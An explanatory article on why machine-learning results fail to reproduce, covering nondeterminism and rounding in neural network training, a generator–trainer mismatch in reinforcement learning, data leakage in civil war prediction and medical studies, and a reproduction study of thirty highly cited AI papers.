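Raw responses are worth storing because labels leave out most of what the model returned. In the test on medical device documents, Claude Opus 5.5 changed its quotations on 37 prompts and its label on only 11. With the full text, a second team can see whether the model reached the same label for the same reason, and can fix a faulty extraction program without calling the model again.

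Even full records cannot reveal an error that the model makes every time, like the false 10-point difference between the dividend groups. To catch it, the authors need to have people label a sample of the texts, then compare those labels with the model's in each group. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* warns that without such validation data, the choice of model or prompt can change a coefficient's size, significance and even sign.

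## The same neural network trained twice

Many machine-learning papers involve training a new model instead of testing a finished one, and rounding errors can grow much more during training. In each of many thousands of cycles, the training program computes the gradient, which is the direction each parameter should move to reduce the model's error, and moves each parameter a small step that way.

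In training, a rounding difference changes the model's parameters, whereas at inference it has no lasting effect unless it changes a token. The next training step computes its gradient from the altered parameters, so the earlier difference carries over and the step introduces further rounding.

Thread timing can also matter more in training than in text generation. Thinking Machines found no shared totals in a language model's forward pass, but a common attention kernel can use them when it computes gradients. One widely used version of the kernel avoids them but does 40% more arithmetic.

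### Sixteen runs with the same seeds

In *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems* (2020), Pham, Qian and colleagues measured how much identical training runs differ. They trained six image-recognition networks 16 times each on one machine, with the same data, settings and software. One set of runs used different seeds. The other used fixed seeds, which gave all 16 runs the same starting parameters, order of examples and random changes to the images. They repeated this with several combinations of software libraries. The table shows the widest accuracy gap they found for each network, in percentage points, with the standard deviation of the 16 runs in brackets.

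| Network | Parameters | Gap with seeds varying | Gap with seeds fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet1 | 7,206 | 10.8 (2.6) | 0.1 (under 0.1) |
| LeNet4 | 69,362 | 10.6 (2.6) | 0.5 (0.1) |
| LeNet5 | 107,786 | 90.4 (38.7) | 1.2 (0.3) |
| ResNet38 | 565,386 | 1.9 (0.5) | 2.7 (0.6) |
| ResNet56 | 857,706 | 2.1 (0.6) | 1.9 (0.5) |
| WRN-28-10 | 36,536,884 | 2.8 (0.8) | 2.9 (0.7) |

Fixing the seeds made no detectable difference to the spread for the three larger networks, but it removed nearly all of the spread for the small LeNet networks, which read handwritten digits. LeNet5's spread without fixed seeds comes from four runs that started from bad random parameters and never got above 20% accuracy. Runs that share a seed start from the same parameters, so they would probably all succeed or all fail. The 1.2-point spread with a fixed seed is therefore weak evidence of LeNet5's reliability, because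 a different seed might have made all 16 runs fail.

Rounding doesn't account for everything in the right-hand column. Pham and colleagues point out that software libraries often prepare training data in several parallel processes, which can finish in a different order each time, changing the order of the examples even when the seed is fixed. Exact arithmetic would not prevent that. Libraries also time several versions of an operation at the start of a run and keep the fastest, which may differ between runs and affect the result through rounding.

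The paper's most striking figure is less informative than it looks. Among the 16 fixed-seed runs of WRN-28-10, accuracy on photographs of camels ranged from 38.1% to 90.5%. The test set had only 21 camels, so the range is 8 to 19 correct answers. This was also the largest gap among 100 categories and many software combinations, and with so many small groups, chance alone would make the largest gap look dramatic.

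Overall accuracy matters more for published claims. ResNet56 averaged 91.2% over its fixed-seed runs and ResNet38 averaged 90.3%, a difference Pham and colleagues found statistically significant. But the worst ResNet56 run scored 90.4% and the best ResNet38 run scored 91.4%, so a researcher who ran each network once could have reported the weaker one as a one-point improvement. If scores are normally distributed, the reported effect size implies that a single run of each would rank the networks in the wrong order about 12% of the time.

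Pham and colleagues sampled 454 papers from leading conferences and found that only about a fifth of the 225 that trained and evaluated models had repeated identical runs. Of the 901 researchers and practitioners who answered their survey, 84% did not know or were unsure whether runs could differ with fixed seeds. One paper claimed a gain of 0.8 points over WRN-28-10, well within that network's range across identical runs.

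### Separating seeds from hardware and software

Pham and colleagues never varied the seeds while holding the arithmetic exact, so they could not say how much variation the seeds alone produce. Two years later, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues ran that experiment in *Randomness in Neural Network Training*. They trained networks with only the seeds varying (and deterministic software), with only the hardware and software noise, with both, and with neither. They averaged the results of ten runs per condition, or five for ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. They used several generations of NVIDIA processor as well as Google's TPUs.

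ResNet-50 averaged 76.6% accuracy on ImageNet in each noisy condition. The standard deviation was 0.10 points with varying seeds, 0.05 with hardware and software noise alone, and 0.10 with both. On the smaller image sets, neither source consistently caused more variation than the other.

The networks disagreed on individual images much more than their accuracies suggest. Two ResNet-50 networks trained from the same seeds gave different labels to 14.68% of the test images, compared with 14.89% for networks trained from different seeds. Accuracy also varied more between runs for small groups of people. In a set of celebrity photographs, accuracy on older people varied up to 3.3 times as much as overall accuracy. Older people with the feature that the network had to detect made up only 2.5% of the training data. Variation like this could undermine a study of fairness between groups without changing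 the conclusions of a study that compares average accuracies.

Zhuang and colleagues also ran a test that isolated the effect of rounding almost perfectly. A gradient is a sum over the examples in a batch, so they put all 50,000 training images into a single batch and varied only their order, which could not change the mathematical sum. The trained networks still disagreed on some test images, and only the order of addition could have caused this.

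This happened even though TPUs repeat a calculation exactly, and accuracy on a TPU did not vary when every seed was fixed. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports identical predictions from five runs on CPUs with all randomness removed, whereas on graphics processors the parameters diverged within 100 steps. Deterministic software removes this variation on graphics processors too, but it raised processor time by between 1% and 111% for ten common networks in tests by Zhuang and colleagues.

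The same seed may not produce the same random numbers on two machines. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) found that five types of NVIDIA processor generated identical lists of random integers from the same seed up to 40,960 entries, but that the oldest type's output differed from the others' at 40,961. The study still replicated training runs between every pair of the Titan XP, RTX 2080 Ti and A40. Exact retraining on different hardware is therefore possible, but it takes more than the same seed and code.

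### One flipped bit

*Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) investigates why such different disturbances produce similar spreads. Summers and Dinneen trained a 14-layer network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and held every source of randomness fixed. Then they trained it again after changing one parameter in the first layer by the smallest amount that FP32 allows, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313.

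After one pass through the training data, the two networks' accuracies differed by 0.18 points. After two passes the gap was 2.33 points, and after three it was 10.42 (41.27% against 30.85%). The gap then narrowed as both networks learned the task, and they finished as different networks with accuracies of 90.12% and 90.0%.

To measure the effect properly, Summers and Dinneen trained 100 networks for each source of variation.

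| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy, in points | Images on which two runs disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting parameters | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Order of the training images | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Low-level software noise | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All sources together | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One bit of one starting parameter | 0.21 | 10.6% |

Any one source of nondeterminism produces almost as much disagreement between training runs as all of them together, and so does changing a single bit. A small language model behaved the same way.

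The flipped bit spread the scores nearly as widely as a full change of seeds. In all seven image experiments in the paper, the standard deviation from the flipped bit was 72% to 95% of that from all sources of randomness together. The exception was MNIST, an easy set of handwritten digits, where two runs that differed by one bit disagreed on 0.30% of images and two fully random runs on 0.56%.

### Whether rounding creates the spread or only triggers it

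These results are evidence against calling rounding the root cause. If the smallest possible change to the parameters scatters the results about as widely as a new seed, then the scatter comes from the training process, which is extremely sensitive to its starting point. Rounding triggers the scatter, but so would any other change to the parameters.

The experiments bear out most of the argument's predictions. Exact arithmetic should leave the spread in place as long as the seeds vary, and Zhuang and colleagues found this with ResNet-50. Rounding should not affect a model whose training is stable. Summers and Dinneen confirmed this with linear models, which have no hidden layers and whose training error has a single lowest level. After a one-bit change, every test prediction was the same at the end of training. When they added one hidden layer, the standard deviation of accuracy rose to 0.14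 or 0.28 points, depending on the type of layer.

The size of the initial change should not matter either, but the evidence for this is mixed. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (Jordan, 2023) repeated the experiment by multiplying one parameter by 1.001. In trainings of 128 passes through the data, the altered network disagreed with the original on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for networks trained from different seeds. In short trainings, altering one parameter produced 7.0% to 7.5% disagreement, and changing the seed produced about 8.5%. A tiny change needs time to grow, so rounding is a weaker source of variation than the seed in short trainings.

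The best reply is that a trigger is still a cause, and that this one cannot be published the way seeds can, because researchers have no record of the order in which a processor added its numbers. If a second team has the original code, data and seeds, and nothing else differs, only rounding can make its network come out differently. Exact arithmetic would then remove the whole discrepancy, as it did in the CPU runs, so by the counterfactual test rounding causes the failure, however unstable the training is.

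The reply holds for exact repetition but is much weaker for conclusions, because exact arithmetic also repeats a lucky result. If a researcher had drawn the unlucky pair of scores for ResNet56 and ResNet38, every team using the same seeds would have reproduced the false finding that the weaker network was better. In the terms of Gundersen and colleagues, the study would be outcome reproducible even though its conclusion was false.

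Jordan's results suggest that most of this spread reflects how well each trained network happened to suit the particular test images, rather than how accurate it would be on new ones. He trained the same network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, and accuracy on the 10,000 test images ranged over 1.4 points, with a standard deviation of 0.149. When he split the test images in half, the quarter of runs that did best on the first half beat the average on the second half by only 0.02 points.

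The pattern is what independent luck on each image would produce. If a share εᵢ of the runs gets image i wrong, and errors on different images are unrelated, the variance of accuracy over n images is

(1/n²) × Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ).

For Jordan's network, this formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, only slightly less than he measured. The difference implies that the networks' true accuracy varied by only about 0.03 points. Pham and colleagues tested on 2,500 images, and the formula suggests they would have seen roughly half as much spread with 10,000.

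In some cases, though, one run can produce a better model than another. Jordan estimates that the true accuracy of networks trained mostly on photographs varied by 0.26 points between runs on the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 0.03 on ordinary test images. Short training runs also produced real differences in quality, as did fine-tuning a large version of the language model BERT. In these cases, a team that repeats the work with different rounding may get a worse model, not just a less lucky score.

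### Data, seeds and tuning compared

A published comparison also depends on which examples the researchers happened to collect and how they tuned the model's settings. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, compared these sources of variation on five tasks, including image recognition, sentiment classification and a problem in immunology. For each source, they trained 200 times, varying only that source. To imitate collecting a new dataset, they drew training examples at random from the existing data, with repeats allowed, and tested on examples they had not drawn.

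Resampling the data caused the most variance. The starting parameters generally caused less than half as much, and the order of the examples had about the same effect as the starting parameters. The researchers also ran automatic searches for good settings, with up to 200 trials per search, and repeated each search 20 times. The choice of settings added, on average, as much variance as the starting parameters.

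Bouthillier and colleagues had worked to remove variation from rounding, so this comparison showed little of it. They ran each task on one type of processor with one version of the software, and switched on deterministic operations. With all seeds fixed, four of the five tasks then repeated exactly, and only image segmentation, which labels every pixel of a picture, still varied. They noticed that different graphics processors gave different results but did not measure by how much. The experiment therefore shows that variation from rounding can be controlled on one machine, but not how large it is between laboratories.

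They advise researchers to vary as many sources of randomness as possible, contrary to the usual effort to make runs repeat, because an average over many seeds, data splits and data orders is more informative about a method than a single run that repeats perfectly. Repeating the full search for settings before every run would be ideal, but it usually takes too much computing. They found that searching once and varying everything else comes close to this ideal with a fifty-first of the computation.

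They also propose claiming an improvement only if the new method would probably beat the old one in at least three out of four paired runs. Detecting that reliably takes 29 trainings of each method, which is practical for small networks. Such a test is needed because the benchmark variance they found was about as large as the typical published improvement.

### Larger language models

Many papers on large language models train each model only once. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) gives cost as the reason for its single runs. Instead of repeating full runs, its researchers completed the last 10% of a 1.6-billion-parameter model's training three times, on different data each time. The average scores over ten tests were 55.7%, 55.5% and 55.6%, but scores on one common-sense test ranged from 63.1% to 64.8%. This procedure probably understates the variation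 between full runs, because the three runs shared the first 90% of their training.

Smaller language models can be trained repeatedly. van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025), in *PolyPythias*, released 45 new training runs, nine seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Training went much the same way whatever the seed, although a few runs were outliers. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured the sources of variation separately for a model of 300 million parameters. The model's loss, a measure of prediction error, had a standard deviation of 0.0082 when both the starting parameters and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the parameters varied, and 0.0072 when only the order varied. This resembles the pattern in image networks, though each figure is based on five runs and could easily be off by a third.

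*Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i* (Thomas, 2026) reports a contrary result from a hobby-scale experiment. Thomas trained seven extra copies of a small language model to check whether his improvements were real. The largest improvement had cut the loss by 2%, and another by only 0.3%. Changing the starting parameters affected the outcome considerably, but other randomness in training had little effect when the starting parameters were the same. If rounding behaved like that other randomness, it would matter less than the seed for such models. Jordan's short training runs suggest the same.

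How much the seed matters also depends on what a paper claims. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether training first on synthetic data helps a language model, using three seeds for each approach. The gains on general tasks had the same sign every time. On a grammar test, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a team using one seed could have reported that the method helps or harms grammar.

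Fine-tuning, in which researchers train an existing model further on a narrower task, can be even less stable. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) fine-tuned language models with five seeds and reports a variance of 18.22, or a standard deviation of about 4.3 points, on RTE, a test of whether one sentence implies another. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), researchers treated gaps between training recipes as real until they repeated one recipe with new seeds and kept everything else the same, including greedy decoding. The variance between runs was about twice the sampling variance that papers usually report as their error bar.

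All of these experiments varied seeds or data. They show how unstable language model training is, and therefore how far a rounding difference might spread, but they do not measure how far it does. Measuring that would require training the same model repeatedly with every seed fixed, as Pham and Zhuang did for image networks.

### When the generator and the trainer disagree

Rounding can also affect reinforcement learning because it uses two programs. A serving program generates answers, then a training program recomputes the probability of each token in them and adjusts the parameters to make the rewarded answers more likely. This calculation assumes that the answers came from the same probabilities the training program computes. Researchers call training on such answers on-policy learning. In practice, the two programs use different kernels and round differently, so the answers come from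 slightly different probabilities.

Thinking Machines tested the effect of this mismatch by training a Qwen2.5-VL model in three ways on mathematics problems, with answers of up to 4,096 tokens. They measured the mismatch as the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

In the run with no correction, the reward collapsed partway through training, and the loss and divergence both jumped at about step 318. In another run, the researchers changed the serving and training programs to produce bitwise identical results. The divergence stayed at exactly zero, and training went smoothly.

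The remaining run kept the mismatch and corrected for it statistically, with a method called importance weighting. If the server generates an answer with probability q and the trainer would have given it probability p, the trainer multiplies that answer's contribution by p/q. Answers that the server produced too often count for less, and those it produced too rarely count for more. On average, the result is what the trainer would have got from its own answers:

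average over p of R = average over q of (p/q) × R,

where R is the quantity that the trainer wants to estimate. This run also trained smoothly, with a divergence of about 0.001 and occasional spikes.

Even a divergence of 0.001 adds up over a long answer. If that figure is an average per token, the total for an answer of 4,096 tokens is about 4, so the two programs would often assign very different probabilities to the same complete answer. This helps explain how differences in the last few digits could do so much harm.

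The case passes the counterfactual test, because exact agreement between the trainer and the server prevented the collapse. But importance weighting also prevented it, so the failure required both a numerical mismatch and a training method that did not correct for it. Repeatability alone would not have been enough. If each program had given the same output every time but the two had still rounded differently, the mismatch would have remained and the reward might have collapsed the same way on every attempt. Thinking Machines needed deterministic inference first because a trainer cannot exactly match a server whose output varies for identical requests.

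The evidence is three training runs, one of each kind, on one model and one set of problems. Training runs vary for many reasons, so these three cannot show how often an uncorrected mismatch leads to collapse. The divergence and the loss also jumped together, so it is unclear which came first. The two smooth runs are better evidence that the mismatch caused the collapse, because they dealt with the mismatch in unrelated ways and both avoided the collapse. Researchers who reported only the uncorrected run could have blamed their training method for a failure that began with two programs rounding differently.

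## Civil war prediction and data leakage

Training the same network twice can give two different scores. Data leakage causes a different kind of failure, in which every run gives the same inflated score. One of the best-documented cases comes from political science, where researchers predict civil wars from facts about a country, such as its income, terrain and form of government.

The older models use logistic regression, which weights each fact, adds them up and converts the total into a probability. From 2016, several papers reported that more complex models did far better. These included random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, and AdaBoost, which builds trees one after another, giving more weight to the cases the previous tree got wrong.

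Kapoor and Narayanan found 124 candidate papers on civil war prediction published between January 2016 and May 2021. Fifteen of these predicted civil war and tested the model on data not used in training, and 12 of the 15 shared their complete code and data. Four of the 12 contained errors. These were the only four that claimed complex models beat logistic regression, and all had appeared in leading political science journals.

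### Four papers and their errors

The four papers are by David Muchlinski and colleagues (2016), Colaresi and Mahmood (2017), Yu Wang (2019), and Aaron Kaufman and colleagues (2019). The table compares each paper's leading complex model with its best logistic regression. In the first three rows, the score is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen case where war broke out than to a randomly chosen case where it did not. The last row shows the share of correct predictions.

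| Paper | Error | Complex model, published | Complex model, re-run | Complex model, corrected | Logistic regression, published | Logistic regression, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues | Filled gaps in training and test data together | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | Reused Muchlinski's filled-in data | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
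| Wang | Reused Muchlinski's filled-in data | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Kaufman and colleagues | Predicted war from variables that record war | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.974 | 0.987 | 0.972 |

Data on poor or unstable countries have many gaps, and researchers often fill them with estimates, a step called imputation. In Muchlinski's test data, over 95% of the values were missing, and 70 of the 90 variables had no values at all. The paper did not report this. The team imputed the training and test data together, using the outcome that the model was meant to predict. Each country therefore received values typical of war or peace, depending on which it was actually in.

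The most important variable in the random forest was the share of agricultural exports in a country's economy. In the original data, the values for war and peace overlapped heavily, but the filled-in values separated completely. The random forest could learn the narrow range that contained the peace values. Logistic regression has only one weight per variable and cannot represent such a range, so the leak helped it less.

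Kapoor and Narayanan confirmed the mechanism with a simulation. They created 2,000 cases with one informative variable, deleted a growing share of its values, and filled the gaps using Muchlinski's method. The model's apparent accuracy rose as they deleted more data.

Muchlinski's team also published its training data with the missing values filled in, which Colaresi and Mahmood, and later Wang, reused. Wang's paper was a critique of Muchlinski's, but neither it nor another published critique identified the leak. The leak remained in the revised code that Muchlinski's team released in reply.

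Kaufman and colleagues made a different mistake. The variables they gave their models included one that equals 1 in any year when a civil war starts, and others that count the wars in progress according to other researchers' lists. Their best model was 99.0% accurate, compared with 86.1% for a rule that always predicts peace. Without those variables, AdaBoost was 97.4% accurate, compared with 97.5% for a rule that repeats the previous year's outcome.

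None of the four claims of clear superiority held up. Wang's came closest, but the advantage it reported shrank from 0.14 to 0.01. When Kapoor and Narayanan trained Wang's models on the years before 1988 and tested them on later ones, as a real forecaster would have to, the best logistic regression scored higher than AdaBoost, 0.80 to 0.77.

The corrected scores are too imprecise to show that logistic regression is better. Colaresi and Mahmood's test data contained only 29 outbreaks of war, so a score of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.05, and the gap between 0.75 and 0.79 could easily be chance. Kapoor and Narayanan also warn that a test set with 95% of its values missing is poor even if researchers fill them in correctly. Nine of the 12 papers reported neither significance tests nor uncertainty when comparing models. One of the papers without leakage reported a score of 0.85 based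 on 11 outbreaks of war, and Kapoor and Narayanan put its 95% interval at 0.66 to 0.95.

### Whether exact arithmetic would have helped

Rounding caused none of these failures, because exact arithmetic would have produced the same inflated scores. When Kapoor and Narayanan re-ran the original analyses, every score for Colaresi and Mahmood's paper and for Wang's matched the published figure to two decimal places, and the scores for Kaufman's paper matched to within 0.001. Re-running the analyses alone would not have exposed the leakage in any of the three papers.

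Kapoor and Narayanan reproduced Muchlinski's results less closely, with two of the logistic regression scores moving from 0.69 to 0.78 and from 0.90 to 0.83. They used the team's revised code, which may explain the difference. Rounding is an unlikely explanation because logistic regression usually has a single best solution, like the linear models that Summers and Dinneen found to be insensitive to a flipped bit. The leak was the larger problem, since removing it cut the random forest's score from 0.95 to 0.64.

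### Finding patterns in noise

Leakage can make a useless model look good. For example, suppose a researcher has ten patients, some ill and some healthy, and a table with 5,000 columns of coin tosses. The chance that a given column matches all ten diagnoses is 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so about five columns will match by luck.

The researcher picks one of these five columns, trains a model on six patients and tests it on the other four. The model gets all four right. The test is unfair because the researcher used those four patients' diagnoses to choose the column, even though the model never trained on them. If the researcher had chosen a column using only the six training patients, about 78 columns would have matched perfectly. On average, those columns would have been right about half the time on the other four patients.

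scikit-learn's *Common pitfalls*, a guide to a popular machine-learning library, has a larger version with 200 rows, 10,000 columns of random numbers and random labels. Choosing the 25 most predictive columns from all the rows, and only then setting aside 50 rows for testing, gives an accuracy of 76%, or 38 of the 50. Choosing them from the other 150 rows gives 50%. The example fixes every seed, so a reader who runs the faulty version should get 76% too.

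### Eight types of leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan sort leakage into eight types.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No test set | Researchers test the model on the data that trained it | |
| Joint preprocessing | Training and test data pass through a step such as imputation together | Muchlinski's civil war data |
| Joint feature selection | Test rows help to choose the variables | The coin tosses |
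| Duplicates | The same record is in both the training and test data | |
| Illegitimate features | A variable gives away the answer | Predicting high blood pressure from the use of blood-pressure drugs |
| Temporal leakage | The model trains on data from later than the events it has to predict | Shuffling years before splitting the data |
| Dependent samples | Related records are on both sides of the split | Tissue images from one patient in both sets |
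| Sampling bias | The test data do not represent the population in the claim | Leaving out borderline cases of autism |

Kapoor and Narayanan count sampling bias as leakage, which researchers had not done before. They include it because both problems arise from a misleading association between the variables and the outcome, and both inflate the score. Under a narrower definition, some of their cases would be bad sampling rather than leakage.

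Some types of leakage do much more harm than others. In *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, Sharma (2026) compared leaky and clean versions of the same analysis on eight datasets with three kinds of model. On the scale used for the civil war models, using all the rows to choose variables raised the score by 0.019 on average, and copying a fifth of the test rows into the training data raised it by 0.015. Target encoding on all the data raised it the most, by 0.024. This method replaces a category with the average outcome of its members, so the average can include the test rows' own outcomes. Filling in missing values with the median of all the data made almost no difference.

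Joint imputation did little harm in Sharma's tests but severely distorted the results in Muchlinski's paper, partly because Sharma removed only 20% of the values, while more than 95% were missing from Muchlinski's test data. Sharma also imputed with medians, which don't depend on the outcome, whereas Muchlinski's method used the outcome.

*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) found a similar pattern across 2,047 datasets. Preprocessing leaks that did not use the outcome changed scores by 0.005 or less. Selecting the best of several models by their test scores added 0.040, and keeping the best of ten seeds added 0.045. The gain from seeds disappeared in datasets with about 5,000 rows or more.

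These averages are much smaller than the drops of 0.12 to 0.30 for the first three civil war papers. Many papers with data leakage may therefore have overstated their scores without reaching a wrong conclusion.

### How many papers leakage affects

To estimate how widespread the problem is, Kapoor and Narayanan collected reviews in which researchers had found such errors in their own fields.

| Version | Reviews | Fields | Affected papers |
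|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint, 2022 | 20 | 17 | 329 |
| Journal article, 2023 | 22 | 17 | 294 |
| Online list, May 2024 | 41 | 30 | 648 |

The total fell in 2023 even though the journal article covered two more reviews. The preprint had counted all 62 papers in a review of COVID-19 imaging and all 30 in a review of computer security, but Kapoor and Narayanan's online list gives 16 and 22 for those reviews. These corrections remove 54 papers and the two added reviews contribute 19, which gives the 2023 total of 294.

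Much of the later rise to 648 came from one review of legal prediction, which found errors in 156 of 171 papers. Without it, the total would be 492. The total rose because the list of reviews grew, so the increase doesn't show that leakage became more common.

Twenty of the 41 reviews also give the number of papers they examined. Together they found problems in 560 of 1,014 papers, or 55%. The share ranges from 15% in one neuroimaging review to 100% in reviews of satellite imaging and family relations.

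Kapoor and Narayanan did not sample papers or fields at random and could include only fields where somebody had looked for errors, so their 55% is not an estimate for machine-learning research as a whole. Researchers may be more likely to review a field when its results look suspicious, which would raise the share, but most reviewers did not check the code, which would lower it. In *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, a 2024 post on their newsletter AI Snake Oil, they call the total of about 650 papers a vast underestimate. They suspect that medical fields dominate the list because those fields put more effort into checking published work.

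The survey also did not measure rounding, so it cannot show that leakage causes failures more often than nondeterminism does. It shows that leakage has affected hundreds of papers, but nobody has compiled a similar list for rounding. This may be partly because readers can spot some kinds of leakage in a paper's methods description, but can detect a rounding error only by rerunning the analysis.

### Audits from 2025 and 2026

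More recent audits have found the same errors, mostly in medicine. Racz and Csukly (2026), in *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection*, examined 95 papers on detecting schizophrenia from electrical recordings of the brain and found leakage in 61. The median of the best reported accuracies was 97% in papers with leakage and 86% in those without.

The main cause was how researchers divided the recordings. They cut each person's recording into pieces a few seconds long and split the pieces at random between the training and test data, so the same person was in both. A model could then learn to recognise the person instead of the disease.

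Racz and Csukly tested the effect on three public datasets. On a dataset of 14 patients and 14 healthy people, the accuracy of a method based on decision trees fell from 97.5% to 64.7% when each person's pieces stayed on one side of the split. The accuracy of a much newer kind of model, pretrained on a large and varied collection of brain recordings, fell from 98.3% to 73.1%. On another dataset, a neural network lost only 4 points, which was not statistically significant.

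Studies of Alzheimer's disease have the same problem. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis* (2025) reports that only 2 of 44 studies met all three of its conditions for credible results. In one experiment covered by the review, accuracy was 94% when slices of the same person's brain scan could fall on both sides of the split and 66% when they could not.

Leakage also occurs in shared benchmarks. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) examines tests for models that answer questions about tissue images. The highest reported accuracies consistently came from models whose training data included over 90% of the test cases. The developers of the SlideChat model had acknowledged the overlap and built a filtered test, but several later papers used the unfiltered version without mentioning the problem. Some tests may be easier than others,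 so the comparison does not show how much of the accuracy came from leakage.

*Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) reports that public collections of brain-tumour scans were heavily contaminated, but that removing the contamination left the score unchanged. A paper's score may therefore not be inflated even if its data is contaminated. Similarly, getting the same score after removing duplicates does not show that the benchmark is sound.

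The most favourable audit is *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* (2026), which rated 85 of 91 studies at low risk of leakage. That may reflect better practice, but the reviewers relied on what the studies reported about their data. The errors in the four civil war papers were visible only in the code and data, so this kind of review could not have found them.

Data leakage can also mislead researchers who did not make the mistake themselves. A meta-analysis pools the results of earlier studies, and pooling does not remove inflation that those studies share. In *Data leakage in machine learning studies creep into meta-analytic estimates*, van de Mortel and van Wingen (2025) criticise a meta-analysis which concluded that brain scans predict the outcome of depression treatment better than clinical information does.

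### Model info sheets, REFORMS and software checks

Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers fill in a model info sheet, a form with 21 questions, and attach it to any paper that bases a scientific claim on a model's performance. The answers have to show that the test data played no part in building the model, that every variable is legitimate, and that the test data represent the population the claim is about. The questions about preprocessing cover the error in the first three civil war papers, and the question about variables covers Kaufman's error.

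Kapoor and Narayanan tried the form on the four papers and concluded that it would have exposed every leak. This is weak evidence that the form works, because they designed it and already knew the errors. Authors who do not know that joint imputation is a mistake might describe it honestly, but a reviewer would still have to recognise the problem. Authors can also answer wrongly, and nobody can check the answers without the code and data.

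*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) is a broader checklist agreed on by 19 researchers from several disciplines. Its 32 items fall into eight groups, one of which covers leakage. Others cover the study's purpose, code and data sharing, uncertainty, and the limits of the conclusions. Authors can use the checklist while designing a study, reviewers can ask for it, and journals can require it.

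As evidence that checklists work, Kapoor and colleagues cite earlier studies in which checklists improved reporting. Better reporting makes errors easier to find, but those studies did not test whether REFORMS or model info sheets reduce leakage. In their 2024 post, Kapoor and Narayanan say researchers have used the leakage paper to document their own models and find leaks in published work. They also say checklists will not help unless research culture changes.

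Software can prevent some errors without relying on anyone's answers. The scikit-learn documentation recommends using a pipeline, which combines data preparation with the model and fits both on the training rows only. In the example with random numbers, a pipeline brings the accuracy back to 50%. It cannot detect that two rows come from the same patient or that a variable reveals the outcome being predicted.

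Other programs look for leaks after the fact. Roth describes one by Urban and colleagues that analyses researchers' code and is correct in 93% of its warnings. That figure does not measure how many leaks it misses. *bioLeak* (2026), a package for biomedical research, combines safeguards during training with checks for duplicates and suspicious variables. In simulations with moderately sized datasets, its main test reliably detected several types of leakage.

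## Thirty highly cited AI papers, reproduced from what their authors shared

Reviews of leakage find errors in papers whose numbers often repeat exactly. Gundersen and colleagues instead tried to repeat the experiments in the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016, and recorded what went wrong.

The team set aside eight of the 30 papers, including the 2016 paper on AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, because repeating them required data or hardware that the team could not realistically get. They spent up to 40 working hours on each of the other 22. They had both code and data for seven of these, but only data for the other 15, so they wrote those programs themselves. They did not contact the original authors, because they thought a paper's documentation should contain everything a reader needs.

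The team counted each method run on each dataset (or mathematical function) as one experiment. They rated a paper a success if every experiment they finished supported the original conclusion, a partial success if only some did, and a failure if none did.

| What the authors shared | Papers | Success | Partial success | Failure | No result | Reproduced at least in part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
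| Code and data | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 86% |
| Data only | 15 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 33% |
| Total | 22 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 50% |

These totals come from the paper's text, and its table of individual results does not quite match them. The table labels one paper a success, nine partial successes and seven failures, which would make 10 of 22 reproduced instead of 11. The extra failure is a paper for which the team finished six experiments, all of which supported the original. Applying the team's definitions to the table's percentages gives 6, 5, 6 and 5, so the labels are probably wrong. The text also describes the 33% as five out of ten papers, but the group has 15.

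With so few papers, both rates are rough. The 95% interval runs from about 49% to 97% for papers with code and data, and from about 15% to 58% for papers with data only. If sharing code made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would turn up about 6% of the time.

### Twenty types of problem

The team recorded 69 problems of 20 types. The last column of the table converts the published shares into counts.

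| Source | Problem | Times met | Of these, in papers not reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Code for the method but not for the experiments | 5 | 1 |
| Code | Random seeds or generators not specified | 4 | 0 |
| Code | Unclear which version of the code the authors used | 3 | 0 |
| Code | Experiment setup missing or different from the article | 2 | 0 |
| Code | Code shared only in compiled, unreadable form | 2 | 2 |
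| Code | Code covers only part of the method | 1 | 0 |
| Code | Poor documentation of the code | 1 | 0 |
| Article | Ambiguous description of the implementation | 12 | 7 |
| Article | Ambiguous description of the experiment | 7 | 5 |
| Article | Settings of the experiment or model not given | 6 | 2 |
| Article | Ambiguous description of the method | 5 | 3 |
| Article | Several ways to do a step, none specified | 2 | 1 |
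| Article | Settings online differ from those in the experiment | 1 | 0 |
| Article | An error in the article | 1 | 0 |
| Data | Dataset online does not match the one described | 5 | 5 |
| Data | Split into training, validation and test data not described | 4 | 4 |
| Data | Processed version of the data not shared | 4 | 3 |
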